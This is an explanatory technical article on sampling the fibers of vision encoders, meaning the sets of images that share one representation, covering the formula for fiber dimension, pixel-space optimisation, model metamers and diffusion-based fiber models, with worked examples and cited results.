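# Sampling the fibers of a vision encoder to see its invariances

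## What a fiber is and why one would sample it

A vision encoder is a program, today almost always a neural network, that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's representation. Other programs use the representation in place of the image. A classifier predicts a label from it, a search engine compares it with the representations of other images, and a language model takes it as input to answer questions about the image. None of these programs can recover information that the encoder leaves out of the representation.

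Fiber sampling is a way to find out what an encoder leaves out. One takes an image, computes its representation, and generates other images, as varied as possible, that have the same representation or very nearly the same. Whatever stays constant across the generated images is probably in the representation, and whatever varies is not. (Only "probably", because a feature can also recur when the generator seldom produces anything else.)

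An encoder φ maps an image x to its representation h = φ(x). A neural network computes in layers, each producing new numbers from those of the layer before, and one can take the representation from any layer. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the representation unchanged. The fiber of h is the set of all inputs with that representation, {x : φ(x) = h}, which some papers call the invariant set or the pre-image. Every image lies in exactly one fiber, so the fibers divide the space of all images into non-overlapping classes, and images in the same class cannot be told apart by their representations.

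Whether an invariance is useful depends on the task. An encoder for recognising dogs benefits from giving the same representation to a dog on grass and the same dog on sand. But if an encoder for chest X-rays gives the same representation to a heart on the left and a heart on the right, it has lost information a doctor needs. Test accuracy may not reveal this loss if hearts on the right are rare in the test set, which is a good reason to examine the fibers directly.

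### A fiber small enough to write down

The usual conversion from colour to grey computes a brightness from the red, green and blue values of a pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 255:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

This can be seen as an encoder for a single pixel that takes three numbers and outputs one. The grey (100, 100, 100) has brightness 100. The raspberry pink (200, 50, 95) has brightness 59.8 + 29.35 + 10.83 = 99.98, which rounds to 100, so the two colours are identical in the black-and-white picture.

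The fiber of the value 100 consists of all colours for which the weighted sum equals exactly 100. These colours form a flat surface cutting through the cube of possible colours. The surface has two dimensions because one can choose red and green freely (within limits), and the equation then fixes blue. With red at 200 and green at 50, blue has to be about 95.18, so the pink above lies very slightly off the fiber, as samples for real encoders also do.

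The same count works in general. Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, give the formula

dim x − rank Dφ = dim φ⁻¹(h)

where φ⁻¹(h) is another way to write the fiber. Dφ is the table of derivatives of the encoder: each row lists how fast one number in the representation changes as each input value changes. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which a small change to the input can alter the representation. The grey converter has one row, (0.299, 0.587, 0.114), hence rank 1, and 3 − 1 = 2. For a whole photograph of N pixels the input has 3N numbers and the output N, which leaves a fiber of 2N dimensions.

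Real encoders lose far more. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) examines encoders including a ResNet-50, a standard image network whose representation has 2,048 numbers. The rank cannot exceed 2,048, so the fiber has at least 194,560 dimensions where the formula holds.

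Rousselot and colleagues require the encoder to be regular for the formula to hold. Roughly, this means that φ is smooth around the fiber and that the rank of Dφ is the same at every point there. Without this condition, the formula can fail. Suppose a converter returned the squared distance of a colour from mid-grey. Only mid-grey is at distance zero, so the fiber for zero is a single point, of dimension 0. But all the derivatives vanish at that point, so the rank is 0 and the formula would give 3. Many real networks also have kinks, where the derivative jumps, and the formula applies only away from them.

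### Why one samples from p(x|h)

The formula gives the size of a fiber but not what its members look like. Nearly all ways of filling a grid with pixel values look like television static, and with almost 200,000 dimensions to move in, one would expect most members of a fiber to look like static as well. Nobody has counted them. There is good evidence, though, that such members exist and are easy to reach. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image. The results, which they call model metamers, matched well, often with correlations close to 1. Yet for the late stages of ten image-recognition networks, people who had to sort the metamers into 16 categories did little better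 than chance, and many of the metamers resembled noise. (A search that begins in noise will favour noisy members, so this gives no estimate of their share.)

That is an important finding about how networks differ from human vision. It is less useful to somebody who wants to know which realistic images an encoder confuses. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, put the problem this way: the map from a representation back to images has a whole set as its value, and one does not want all of that set, only the part that is likely under the distribution of real data. Their remedy, and that of most later work, is to draw images at random from a distribution written p(x|h), read "the probability of x given h". Rousselot and colleagues define it as

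p(x|h) ∝ p(x) if φ(x) = h, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and p(x) is the image prior, a distribution that assigns high probability to the kind of image we care about and almost none to static. We keep the relative probabilities that p(x) gives to images in the fiber and discard images outside it.

In the grey example, the prior p(x) affects which colours are sampled from the fiber of 100, but it doesn't change the encoder or the fiber. If p(x) is uniform over colours, the samples spread evenly over the flat surface, including pinks and purples. If p(x) comes from photographs of forests, the samples are mostly dark greens and browns.

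### Three choices and two aims

To sample a fiber, an analyst has to choose a layer, a query image and an image prior. The layer matters because it determines what information has been lost. Feather and colleagues point out that if two images have the same representation at one layer of a feedforward network, they have the same representation at every later layer. A fiber can therefore grow with depth but cannot shrink. (In networks with shortcut connections, this holds only at points where all the branches have rejoined, and Feather and colleagues used only those points.) *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that deeper layers keep the meaning of an image while losing appearance and spatial detail. In its searches for images with similar features, shallow layers matched colour and texture, while deep layers more often returned images of the same class.

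Sampling holds the representation of a query image fixed, so the choice of query determines the fiber. The results apply only to that fiber. An encoder may keep the position of the main object in one photograph and lose it in another, so a general claim needs many queries. Queries can also be unusual images. Rousselot and colleagues used pictures of objects rendered in the texture of something else, and chest X-rays of patients with unusual anatomy.

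The prior p(x) can also be chosen freely and need not match the encoder's training data. For a safety check, Rousselot and colleagues suggest a prior that contains many high-risk cases. With a narrow prior, sampling misses whole regions of the fiber, while a very broad one produces images of no practical interest.

Fidelity is how close the samples come to the fiber. Samples can't match the target representation h exactly, because representations are continuous numbers and computers round. The remaining gap is usually measured by the fiber loss, which is the squared distance between the sample's representation and h. Consistency is how well the samples follow the intended distribution p(x|h). In the grey example, a sampler that always returned (100, 100, 100) would have perfect fidelity but terrible consistency. If it instead returned realistic colours of any brightness, it would have the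 right sort of variety but no fidelity.

Consistency is much harder to check. A direct test would need many real images from the same fiber, but Bordes and colleagues note that there is usually only one, the query itself. Rousselot and colleagues use an indirect test. They encode many images from p(x), draw samples from each resulting fiber, and pool the samples. If every p(x|h) is right, the pooled samples have the distribution p(x). This test can reveal a bad sampler, but a bad sampler can also pass it. For example, a procedure that always returned the query image would pass, and its fiber loss would be zero. Rousselot and colleagues therefore also built an artificial dataset of coloured digits in which they know the true distribution on each fiber.

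### The reverse of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image with a change that a person would hardly notice but that greatly alters the representation or the predicted label. A fiber sample is the reverse, since the image may change a great deal while the representation barely changes. For this reason, Rousselot and colleagues describe their method as a counterpart to adversarial examples.

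The grey converter shows that the two properties are separate. Its weights add up to 1, so if no colour value changes by more than one unit, the brightness cannot change by more than one unit either. Its fibers are huge even though no tiny change has a large effect.

Whether a large fiber is a fault depends on someone's judgement of what matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, make this explicit by defining an invariance-based adversarial example with reference to an "oracle", for instance a human who labels images. The example is an input that has the same activations as the original but that the oracle assigns to a different class. Turning the dog into a teapot would meet this definition, but moving it from grass to sand would not, because the oracle would still label it a dog.

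They found that such cases are easy to make. They built a classifier that can be run backwards exactly and whose output splits into a part that determines the class and a remainder that doesn't affect it. Then they combined the class part from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. An ordinary ResNet-152 showed the same weakness when attacked by gradient descent, though the match was only approximate. These results concern the final outputs, the 1,000 scores that determine the label, where fibers are largest. An intermediate layer may keep much of the information those scores lack.

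Making a model less sensitive to small perturbations can also make it less sensitive to changes in content. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a test of a model hardened against perturbations up to a certain size, using images whose content had been changed by perturbations within that limit. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images produced by an automated attack and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. A high score for robustness to small perturbations is therefore no evidence that the images in a fiber share the same content.

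### Diffusion models and Tweedie's formula

To draw from p(x|h) one first needs a p(x) that can supply realistic images, and in recent work that is a diffusion model. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea as a pair of processes. The forward one destroys images and requires no learning. It takes a clean image x₀ and adds random noise,

x_t = x₀ + σ_t ε,

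where ε is Gaussian noise, a separate random number for each pixel value, and σ_t sets its strength. As the step t increases, σ_t rises from nearly zero until the image has disappeared.

The network learns the reverse process. During training it receives noisy images along with their noise levels, and it learns to predict the clean image (or, equivalently, the noise) with the smallest average squared error. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the noise each time. Rough layout appears first and fine detail last. The repetition makes diffusion models slow, but it also lets the user steer the process at many points.

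Steering requires some idea, halfway through, of where the process is heading. Tweedie's formula supplies it:

E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p(x_t)

The left side is the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_t, weighted by how plausible each one is. This average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, so a well-trained network approximates it. The score, ∇ log p(x_t), is the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable.

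*Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) contains a short proof. The probability of a noisy image adds up contributions from all clean images: p(x_t) = ∫ p(x_t|x₀) p(x₀) dx₀. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of p(x_t|x₀) with respect to x_t is the same density multiplied by (x₀ − x_t)/σ_t². Differentiating under the integral and multiplying by σ_t² gives

σ_t² ∇p(x_t) = ∫ x₀ p(x_t|x₀) p(x₀) dx₀ − x_t p(x_t).

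Dividing by p(x_t) turns the integral into E[x₀ | x_t] and the left side into σ_t² ∇ log p(x_t), and moving x_t across finishes the proof. The result is much older than diffusion models. *GEPC* (2026) traces it to work by Robbins in 1956 and Efron in 2011. Many diffusion models also shrink the image by a factor √ᾱ_t as they add noise, and for these one divides the right-hand side of the formula by the same factor.

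Suppose that a clean pixel has the value 50 or 150, with equal probability, and that its noisy value is 120. If the noise has strength 10, the clean value was almost certainly 150, and the formula returns 150. If the noise has strength 50, both clean values are plausible, and the formula returns 119, a value that no clean pixel has. For the same reason, the estimate of a whole image is blurred early in the generation, when noise is strong, and sharpens as the noise decreases.

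Tweedie's formula matters for fibers because encoders are meant for clean images. Computing φ(x_t) makes little sense when x_t is mostly noise, but one can apply φ to Tweedie's estimate and compare the result with h. Rousselot and colleagues rely on this at every step, but they also run into its limit: at high noise the estimate contains only coarse structure, while h may depend on fine detail.

### From inverting representations to sampling fibers

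The work began as an attempt to reconstruct images from their representations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used gradient descent to search for an image whose representation matched a given one, with simple penalties to keep the pixels looking natural. They showed five different reconstructions from one representation, which they called "practically equivalent" for the model, and found that invariance increases layer by layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion in one pass, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Such a network returns only one image for each representation, so it doesn't show the variety within a fiber. To show that variety, Rombach and colleagues (2020) used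 a generator that produces many images for one representation. Bordes and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion model instead, which gave sharper pictures. Feather and colleagues kept to direct optimisation because they wanted as little prior as possible. A related line of work, which includes *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), looks for the invariances of single units in a network without using gradients, which suits recordings from a brain. The 2020 and 2021 methods need a newly trained generator for each new encoder, and Rousselot and colleagues think this is largely why the technique never became a routine check. Their 2026 method steers an existing diffusion model towards the fiber, so it needs no training.

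## Generating samples by optimising the image directly

The simplest way to reach a fiber requires no generator, only an encoder whose derivatives one can compute. It works as follows.

1. Compute the target representation h from the query image.
2. Fill a new image with random noise, or take some other picture as the start.
3. Compute the representation of this image and its squared distance from h.
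4. Work backwards through the layers to find how that distance would change if each pixel value changed slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient.
5. Move every pixel value a small step against the gradient and go back to step 3, until the distance stops falling. The encoder itself stays fixed throughout.

Different starts usually end at different images, so repeating the procedure gives several members of the fiber.

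The result of such a search depends on where it starts, as the grey converter shows. Suppose the target brightness is 100 and the search starts at the green (30, 200, 60), whose brightness is 133. The gradient always points along the weights (0.299, 0.587, 0.114), so the colour moves in a straight line and stops at about (8, 156, 51), which is still green. A search that starts at the violet (220, 90, 240) stops at another violet, about (189, 30, 228). Both results are on the fiber, and each keeps the part of its starting colour that does not affect brightness.

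Something similar happens in a neural network. The gradient of the squared distance is 2 Dφᵀ(φ(x) − h), where Dφᵀ is the table of derivatives with its rows and columns exchanged. This is a weighted sum of the rows of Dφ, so a step can only change the image in directions to which the representation currently responds. The step leaves the noise unchanged in all other directions, which are the vast majority for a ResNet-50. (Because the network is not linear, these directions shift as the image changes, so the noise doesn't survive a whole run untouched.) This is one reason an image that began as static often still looks like static when it reaches the fiber.

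### Penalties that keep the image smooth

Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties, or regularisers, to the distance. They searched for the image x that minimises

‖φ(σx) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term is the fiber loss divided by the squared length of h, which puts different layers on a comparable scale. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image as a vector of pixel values, and it keeps the numbers in the search at a convenient size. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

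R_α is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting their mean. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so this term stops pixels from running far outside the normal range. R_V, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2}

The exponent β controls the kind of smoothness. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 100, the penalty with β = 1 is 100 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 10. With β = 2, the penalty is 10,000 for one jump but only 1,000 for ten steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in images reconstructed from a network. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but also blurred the edges.

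Stronger penalties make the image's representation match the target less closely. In a close copy of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, a hundredfold increase in λ_V raised the error at the first layer from 10% to 41% of the average distance between the representations of two test images. At the last layer, the error rose only from 5.3% to 8.5%. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore used a weak penalty for early layers and one a hundred times stronger for the deepest, choosing the strengths partly by looking at the results. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at various positions and sizes. This suggests that those layers retain little information about where the bird is or how large it is.

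But with a much lower penalty, the search still matched the representation very accurately, and the images barely resembled anything natural. So the sketch-like look of the deep reconstructions comes partly from the penalty. Each image is also the endpoint of one search, not a draw from p(x|h), and nobody knows how likely the search is to reach one part of the fiber rather than another.

### Model metamers

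The word "metamer" comes from research on human perception, where it refers to physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. *MAME*, a paper on searching for metamers with feedback from human viewers, describes them as a widely adopted way to compare models with people. If a network has the same invariances as human vision, an image whose representation in the network matches that of a dog photograph should also look like a dog to a person.

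Feather and colleagues tested this without regularisers. They took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, and ran 24,000 gradient steps from white noise for each layer they tested. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations were closer to the photograph's, on three separate measures, than those of any of a million random pairs of training images were to each other. People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category.

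Of the ten standard networks, five were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and five on larger datasets. In most of the networks, metamers from early layers looked much like the original photograph and people recognised them easily. Recognition then fell from layer to layer, to near chance in the late layers. Four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, showed the same decline. Two networks trained to rely more on shape, using images with altered textures, showed it too. Therefore, neither labels nor a preference for texture explains the decline.

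Adversarial training helped much more. Each training step searches for a small change to the image that misleads the network, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. People recognised the metamers of all such networks significantly better, although metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size brought no comparable benefit.

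Something in adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but the evidence suggests that it isn't robustness, meaning resistance to small changes. In a large set of adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a rank correlation of 0.31, P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two variants of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before it reduces the resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. The metamers of the filtering variant were much easier to recognise.

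Other networks also failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of standard networks, so networks trained on photographs do not all share the same invariances. Feather and colleagues infer that many of the invariances are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

They also tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties on a standard AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often than ones made without the penalties, but less often than those of an adversarially trained network. The activations also tended to match less well, and at one early layer only 2 of 400 images made with the strongest penalty passed the checks. A preference for smooth images therefore explains only part of the gap between people and networks.

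### How pixel changes lower the loss without changing the content

An image has so many pixels that tiny changes add up. Suppose one number in the representation depends on each of 196,608 pixel values with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value that has a positive weight by one step out of 255, and lowering all the others by one step, makes no visible difference to the image but raises the number by 1,966. Completely repainting a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, changing each of its 300 values by 200 steps, is easy to see but moves the number by at most 600. Gradient descent responds to how much a change reduces the distance, regardless of whether a person would notice it, so it makes the invisible changes.

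Something similar can happen with real encoders, which are not linear. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite work by Tatu and colleagues (2011), who added carefully structured noise to make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor. A search that starts from a photograph of a cat could likewise end at an image that still looks like a cat but belongs, to within the remaining loss, to the fiber of a dog photograph. We would learn little from that image about which features of dogs the encoder keeps.

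One remedy is to change what the search may adjust. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: the first, E, compresses an image into a short code, and the second, D, turns a code back into an image. Rousselot and colleagues use one to refine fiber samples that some other method has already produced but that are not close enough to the fiber. Their algorithm takes a sample x̃ and the query image x:

1. Compute the starting code z = E(x̃) and the target h = φ(x).
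2. Decode the current code into an image D(z).
3. Compute the fiber loss ‖h − φ(D(z))‖².
4. Take a gradient step on z, with the derivatives passing back through both φ and D.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 100 times, then output D(z).

The search is now limited to images the decoder can produce. Changing one number in the code tends to alter many pixels together, for example by changing the colour of a whole region, and the decoder cannot easily produce a pattern of isolated dots.

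Rousselot and colleagues compared refinement in the code space with pixel descent on their coloured digits, where the colour of the digit has to fit the colour of the background. The encoder under study first converts the picture to black and white, which works properly only if the two colours fit, and then compresses the result. In one sample with slightly wrong colours, refinement in the code space corrected the colours and kept the shape of the digit, while pixel descent altered individual pixels. Pixel descent achieved a small fiber loss even where the black-and-white picture still differed from the original, because the encoder's compression stage removes the remaining differences.

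The comparison of images uses only a single digit, though refining a larger set of samples also gave a lower fiber loss. The search cannot find members of the fiber with features that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, such as fine texture, and the encode-decode step may already remove such features from the original sample.

### Keeping one unit's response while changing everything else

Descent from noise stops when it reaches the fiber. To find out how much change an encoder tolerates, one can explicitly reward distance from a reference image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* introduces a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that does this for a single unit, meaning one number in the network. It searches for an image that differs as much as possible from the reference at a chosen layer (the stretch) while the response of a unit in a later layer changes as little as possible (the squeeze).

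Searches of this kind can also use gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* credits Cadena and colleagues (2018) with related techniques and describes a later application by Ding and colleagues (2023). Ding and colleagues looked for images that strongly excite a neuron in a mouse's visual cortex but differ as much as possible in their pixels. Gradients can't be computed through a living brain, so such work relies on a network trained to predict the neuron's responses, and the accuracy of those predictions limits the results.

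Stretch-and-Squeeze needs only the responses themselves. A pretrained generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 50 codes at a time and ranks the resulting images on both aims. One image ranks above another if it is at least as good on each aim and better on at least one. The algorithm uses the best 30% to choose the next 50 codes, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds.

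The main experiments used output units of a ResNet-50, each of which responds to one category such as "cup". Stretching the pixels themselves mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the pose or viewpoint, or put several objects in the picture. These descriptions are loose, but a simple classifier could tell from the pixels which layer the search had stretched, with near-perfect accuracy for a standard network and above 80% for an adversarially trained one. In vision transformers, stretching a middle layer gave much the same results as stretching a late one.

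These images are not fiber samples in the strict sense. A single unit has a far larger fiber than a whole layer, and the search kept even that one response only roughly. When it stretched the pixels of an adversarially trained network, the response fell by 34% on average. (The reference image was one made to excite the unit as strongly as possible, though, and most of the images still excited it about as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural photographs.)

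*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* also compares its images with metamers of the same 120 photographs. The distances below are measured between each generated image and its photograph, in the layer that the search stretched or matched, and are comparable only within a row. The last two columns give the share of images that other standard networks recognised. Guessing would give about 8%.

| ResNet-50 and layer | Distance, metamers | Distance, stretched images | Distance, two photographs of one class | Recognised, metamers | Recognised, stretched images |
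|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, middle | 978 | 1,935 | 1,478 | 94% | 48% |
| Standard, late | 357 | 858 | 385 | 31% | 78% |
| Adversarially trained, middle | 6.2 | 372 | 201 | 99.7% | 72% |
| Adversarially trained, late | 8.3 | 406 | 239 | 99% | 72% |

The stretched images are farther from their photographs than the metamers in every row, and also farther than two photographs of the same class are from each other. This is partly by construction, since metamers are generated by minimising this distance and stretched images by maximising it. A successful metamer should be almost at distance zero in the layer it matches, and the adversarially trained network's metamers are. At the late layer, though, the standard network's metamers are nearly as far from their photographs as another photograph of the same class. The match there was probably poor, so the two upper rows are weak evidence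 about how much farther stretched images are from the photographs than metamers are.

The recognition figures are harder to interpret. For the standard network, late-layer metamers were mostly unrecognisable, while images stretched at the same layer were the easiest to recognise of all its stretched images. Twenty-five human participants showed the same pattern. Metamers hold a whole layer fixed, whereas stretching holds one output fixed and uses a generator trained on naturalistic images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* credits the generator for the absence, in the standard network's stretched images, of the fine, high-frequency patterns usual in images optimised for such networks. Some of the difference in recognition may therefore reflect the generator rather than the network.

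### Whether unnatural images should count

Feather and colleagues leave out image priors because they want to know whether a network could serve as a model of human vision, and a prior can hide the answer by making every result look natural. If a network treats static as a dog and no person does, the network has an invariance that people lack, which a realistic generator would never have shown.

One objection is that training never constrained the network's behaviour on static. Feather and colleagues partly agree, writing that many different functions fit the same training data, so it is unsurprising that networks which agree on photographs disagree elsewhere. But they reply that changes to training and architecture made metamers more recognisable, so the mismatch isn't inevitable. However, passing their test proves little. The only metamer of an encoder that copies its input is the original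 image, so such an encoder would pass perfectly.

Realistic members are usually more informative for someone who wants to use an encoder, because real image sources, such as X-ray scanners, don't produce static. The exception is when somebody may tamper with the images. An attacker can submit noise, or an image of a cat that the encoder represents as a dog, even if such images rarely occur naturally.

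## Generating samples with a generator trained for one encoder

Direct optimisation starts from scratch for every image and rarely produces a realistic one, even with penalties. The alternative is to train a second network that turns the representations of one particular encoder into images. The training is slow, but afterwards the network can produce realistic images without search. Rousselot and colleagues call such a network a fiber model if it can return many different images for the same representation.

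### Why one image per representation is not enough

A decoder that returns a single image is much easier to train. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, mainly for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders trained on images with captions. The encoder stays fixed and turns a photograph into numbers, the decoder turns those numbers back into an image, and training on 115,000 photographs reduces the squared difference between this image and the original.

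If several images share a representation, the output with the smallest average squared error is their mean. Suppose the training data for the grey converter contain only two colours of brightness 100, a pink (200, 50, 95) and a green (8, 156, 51), equally often. Their mean is (104, 103, 73), a dull olive, from which nobody could tell that the fiber contains a pink and a green. The olive still has the right brightness because the grey converter is linear, but for a neural network, the mean of several images in a fiber may be outside the fiber.

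A loss that rewards realistic detail reduces the blur, but the decoder still produces only one image for each representation. Rombach and colleagues retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder with such a loss on animal photographs and compared it with their own method, which samples many images per representation. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of the features that an image-recognition network called Inception computes for two sets of images. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

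| Layer of AlexNet | FID, sampled images | FID, one image per representation |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods give similar results for layers that retain a lot of the image. At the class probabilities, where very different photographs can have nearly the same representation, the single-image decoder fails completely.

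A single reconstruction is more useful for showing what an encoder keeps, and Allakhverdov and colleagues used such reconstructions to compare SigLIP with SigLIP2. The two encoders have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. The researchers encoded each photograph and its reconstruction with another network and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. SigLIP2 gave significantly better reconstructions at all four image resolutions they tested. They attribute this to the training tasks, which is plausible, although SigLIP2 also learned from captions in many languages and SigLIP only from English ones.

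They also used the decoder to study colour. They swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs, encoded both versions, and computed the matrix that best maps each patch's representation to that of its swapped version. When they applied this matrix to the representation of a new photograph and decoded the result, the picture looked almost the same as one decoded from the swapped photograph. SigLIP2 is therefore not invariant to this swap. A test like this only covers changes chosen in advance, whereas fiber samples can reveal unexpected invariances.

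Counting numbers doesn't settle what is lost either. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, both the image and SigLIP's representation have 150,528 numbers, and the two counts also match at the higher resolutions. Yet the reconstructions improve with resolution. (The decoder actually receives slightly less, because Allakhverdov and colleagues scale the vector of each of the 196 patches to length 1. This removes one dimension per patch.)

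### An invertible network that separates what is kept from what is lost

Rombach and colleagues start with an autoencoder (E and D, as before). Its code z = E(x) should contain everything in the image, including whatever the encoder under study has discarded. They then train an invertible network t, which takes the code z and the representation h = φ(x) and returns a remainder:

v = t(z | h)

For any fixed h, one can run t backwards and recover z from v exactly. So h and v together contain everything in the code, and v should hold only what h lacks. (Their paper writes z for the representation and z̄ for the code.)

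To sample, one needs to know which values of v are plausible. Rombach and colleagues train t so that v follows a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the value of h. The change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of a code:

p(z | h) = N(v; 0, 1) · |det ∇t(z | h)|

Here N is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much t stretches the space around z. If t doubles every small volume there, the codes are packed twice as densely as the corresponding values of v, so their density is twice as high. Training maximises the probability of the codes of real images. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss for one image:

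ℓ = ½‖v‖² − log |det ∇t(z | h)|

The first term alone would push every v to zero, which would make t useless. The second term prevents this by penalising a t that shrinks the space.

When the code is a single number, the simplest network is v = (z − m)/s, where m and s depend on h. The loss becomes ½((z − m)/s)² + log s. For a given h, its average is smallest when m is the mean of the codes that occur with that h and s is their standard deviation. If these codes are 1 and 5, equally often, then m = 3 and s = 2, and drawing v = 0.5 gives the code 3 + 2 · 0.5 = 4. If h already determines the code, s shrinks towards zero and every draw gives nearly the same image, so the variation between samples reflects what h does not determine.

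The example also shows why one such step is not enough, since 4 is not a code that any image has. Rombach and colleagues stack 20 more flexible steps, called coupling blocks. Each one splits its input into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and computes

z₁′ = z₁ · a₁(z₂, h) + b₁(z₂, h)
z₂′ = z₂ · a₂(z₁′, h) + b₂(z₁′, h)

where a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are the outputs of ordinary small networks. To reverse the block, one starts from z₁′ and z₂′. Since z₁′ is known, one can compute a₂ and b₂ again and solve the second line for z₂. With z₂ one can then solve the first line for z₁. The small networks only ever run forwards, so they can be as complicated as one likes. The determinant is also cheap, because it is just the product of the scale factors a₁ and a₂. Between blocks, a fixed shuffle mixes the numbers so that the halves change.

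After training, sampling takes four steps:

1. Compute h = φ(x) from the query image.
2. Draw v from the standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Run the invertible network backwards to get the code z = t⁻¹(v | h).
4. Decode it into an image, D(z).

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives further samples. Each needs only one pass through t⁻¹ and one through D.

The remainder v is an explicit list of numbers, so one can also compute it for a photograph, replace h with the representation of an altered version, and decode the two together. Rombach and colleagues did this with adversarial examples. Because v stays the same, any difference in the decoded image comes from the change in h, so one can see how the attack changed the representation at each layer.

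To measure how much a layer leaves undetermined, one can also compare how much the codes vary when only v changes with how much they vary when both v and the query image change. If the ratio of the first to the second is close to 1, the representation carries little information about the code. The ratio weights all directions in the code equally, though, so a large change in something trivial counts as much as an equally large change in something important.

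The autoencoder does not depend on the encoder under study, so Rombach and colleagues train it once per dataset and reuse it for every encoder and layer. Only t has to be retrained. Sharing the autoencoder also makes comparisons fairer, since a poor decoder affects all the layers being compared.

But the autoencoder's code doesn't hold everything in the image. In most of Rombach and colleagues' experiments the code has 128 numbers, while an image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. The autoencoder can reproduce typical faces or animals from that code, but some detail is lost, and we can't tell from the samples whether φ kept it. For experiments on ImageNet, they used the pretrained image generator BigGAN as the decoder, with a code of 268 numbers, so every sample is an image that BigGAN can produce.

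### A diffusion model that receives the representation

Bordes and colleagues do without the autoencoder and train one diffusion model to produce pixels directly from h. They call it the representation-conditional diffusion model, or RCDM. It is an existing diffusion model, ADM, modified mainly in the normalisation layers.

A layer of an image network computes many channels, each a map of how strongly some feature is present at each place. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from the values u and divides them by a standard deviation σ, then rescales and shifts the result. In an ordinary network, the scale and shift are constants after training. In RCDM they depend on the representation:

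u′ = γ(h) · (u − μ)/σ + β(h)

A fully connected layer first reduces the 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 representation to 512. Normalisation layers in every residual block, the network's repeated unit, then compute γ and β from these 512 numbers, so the representation can amplify some channels and suppress others throughout the network. Bordes and colleagues also tried adding a reduced version of h to the signal that encodes the current noise level, and saw no difference in the samples.

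The reduction to 512 numbers may lose information that matters, which they don't discuss. Because the reduction is a linear map, h can change in at least 1,536 independent directions without affecting the generator. Training should preserve the directions that help most in predicting images, but a faint feature could be in h and still vary between samples. Tests of how close RCDM's samples come to the target representation suggest that this is not a large problem for self-supervised encoders.

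Training is the same as for any diffusion model, except that the network's prediction ε̂ of the added noise ε also depends on h. It minimises

‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, h)‖²

and needs no labels. This is again a squared error, which made the SigLIP decoder return an average. It does less harm here because the diffusion model makes its prediction many times. At the start, x_t is pure noise, and the best guess at the clean image is indeed roughly the average of the fiber. But the sampler moves only a short way towards that guess. As structure emerges from the noise, fewer images fit both x_t and h, so the average covers fewer and fewer of them until the image is sharp. A different starting noise leads to a different image.

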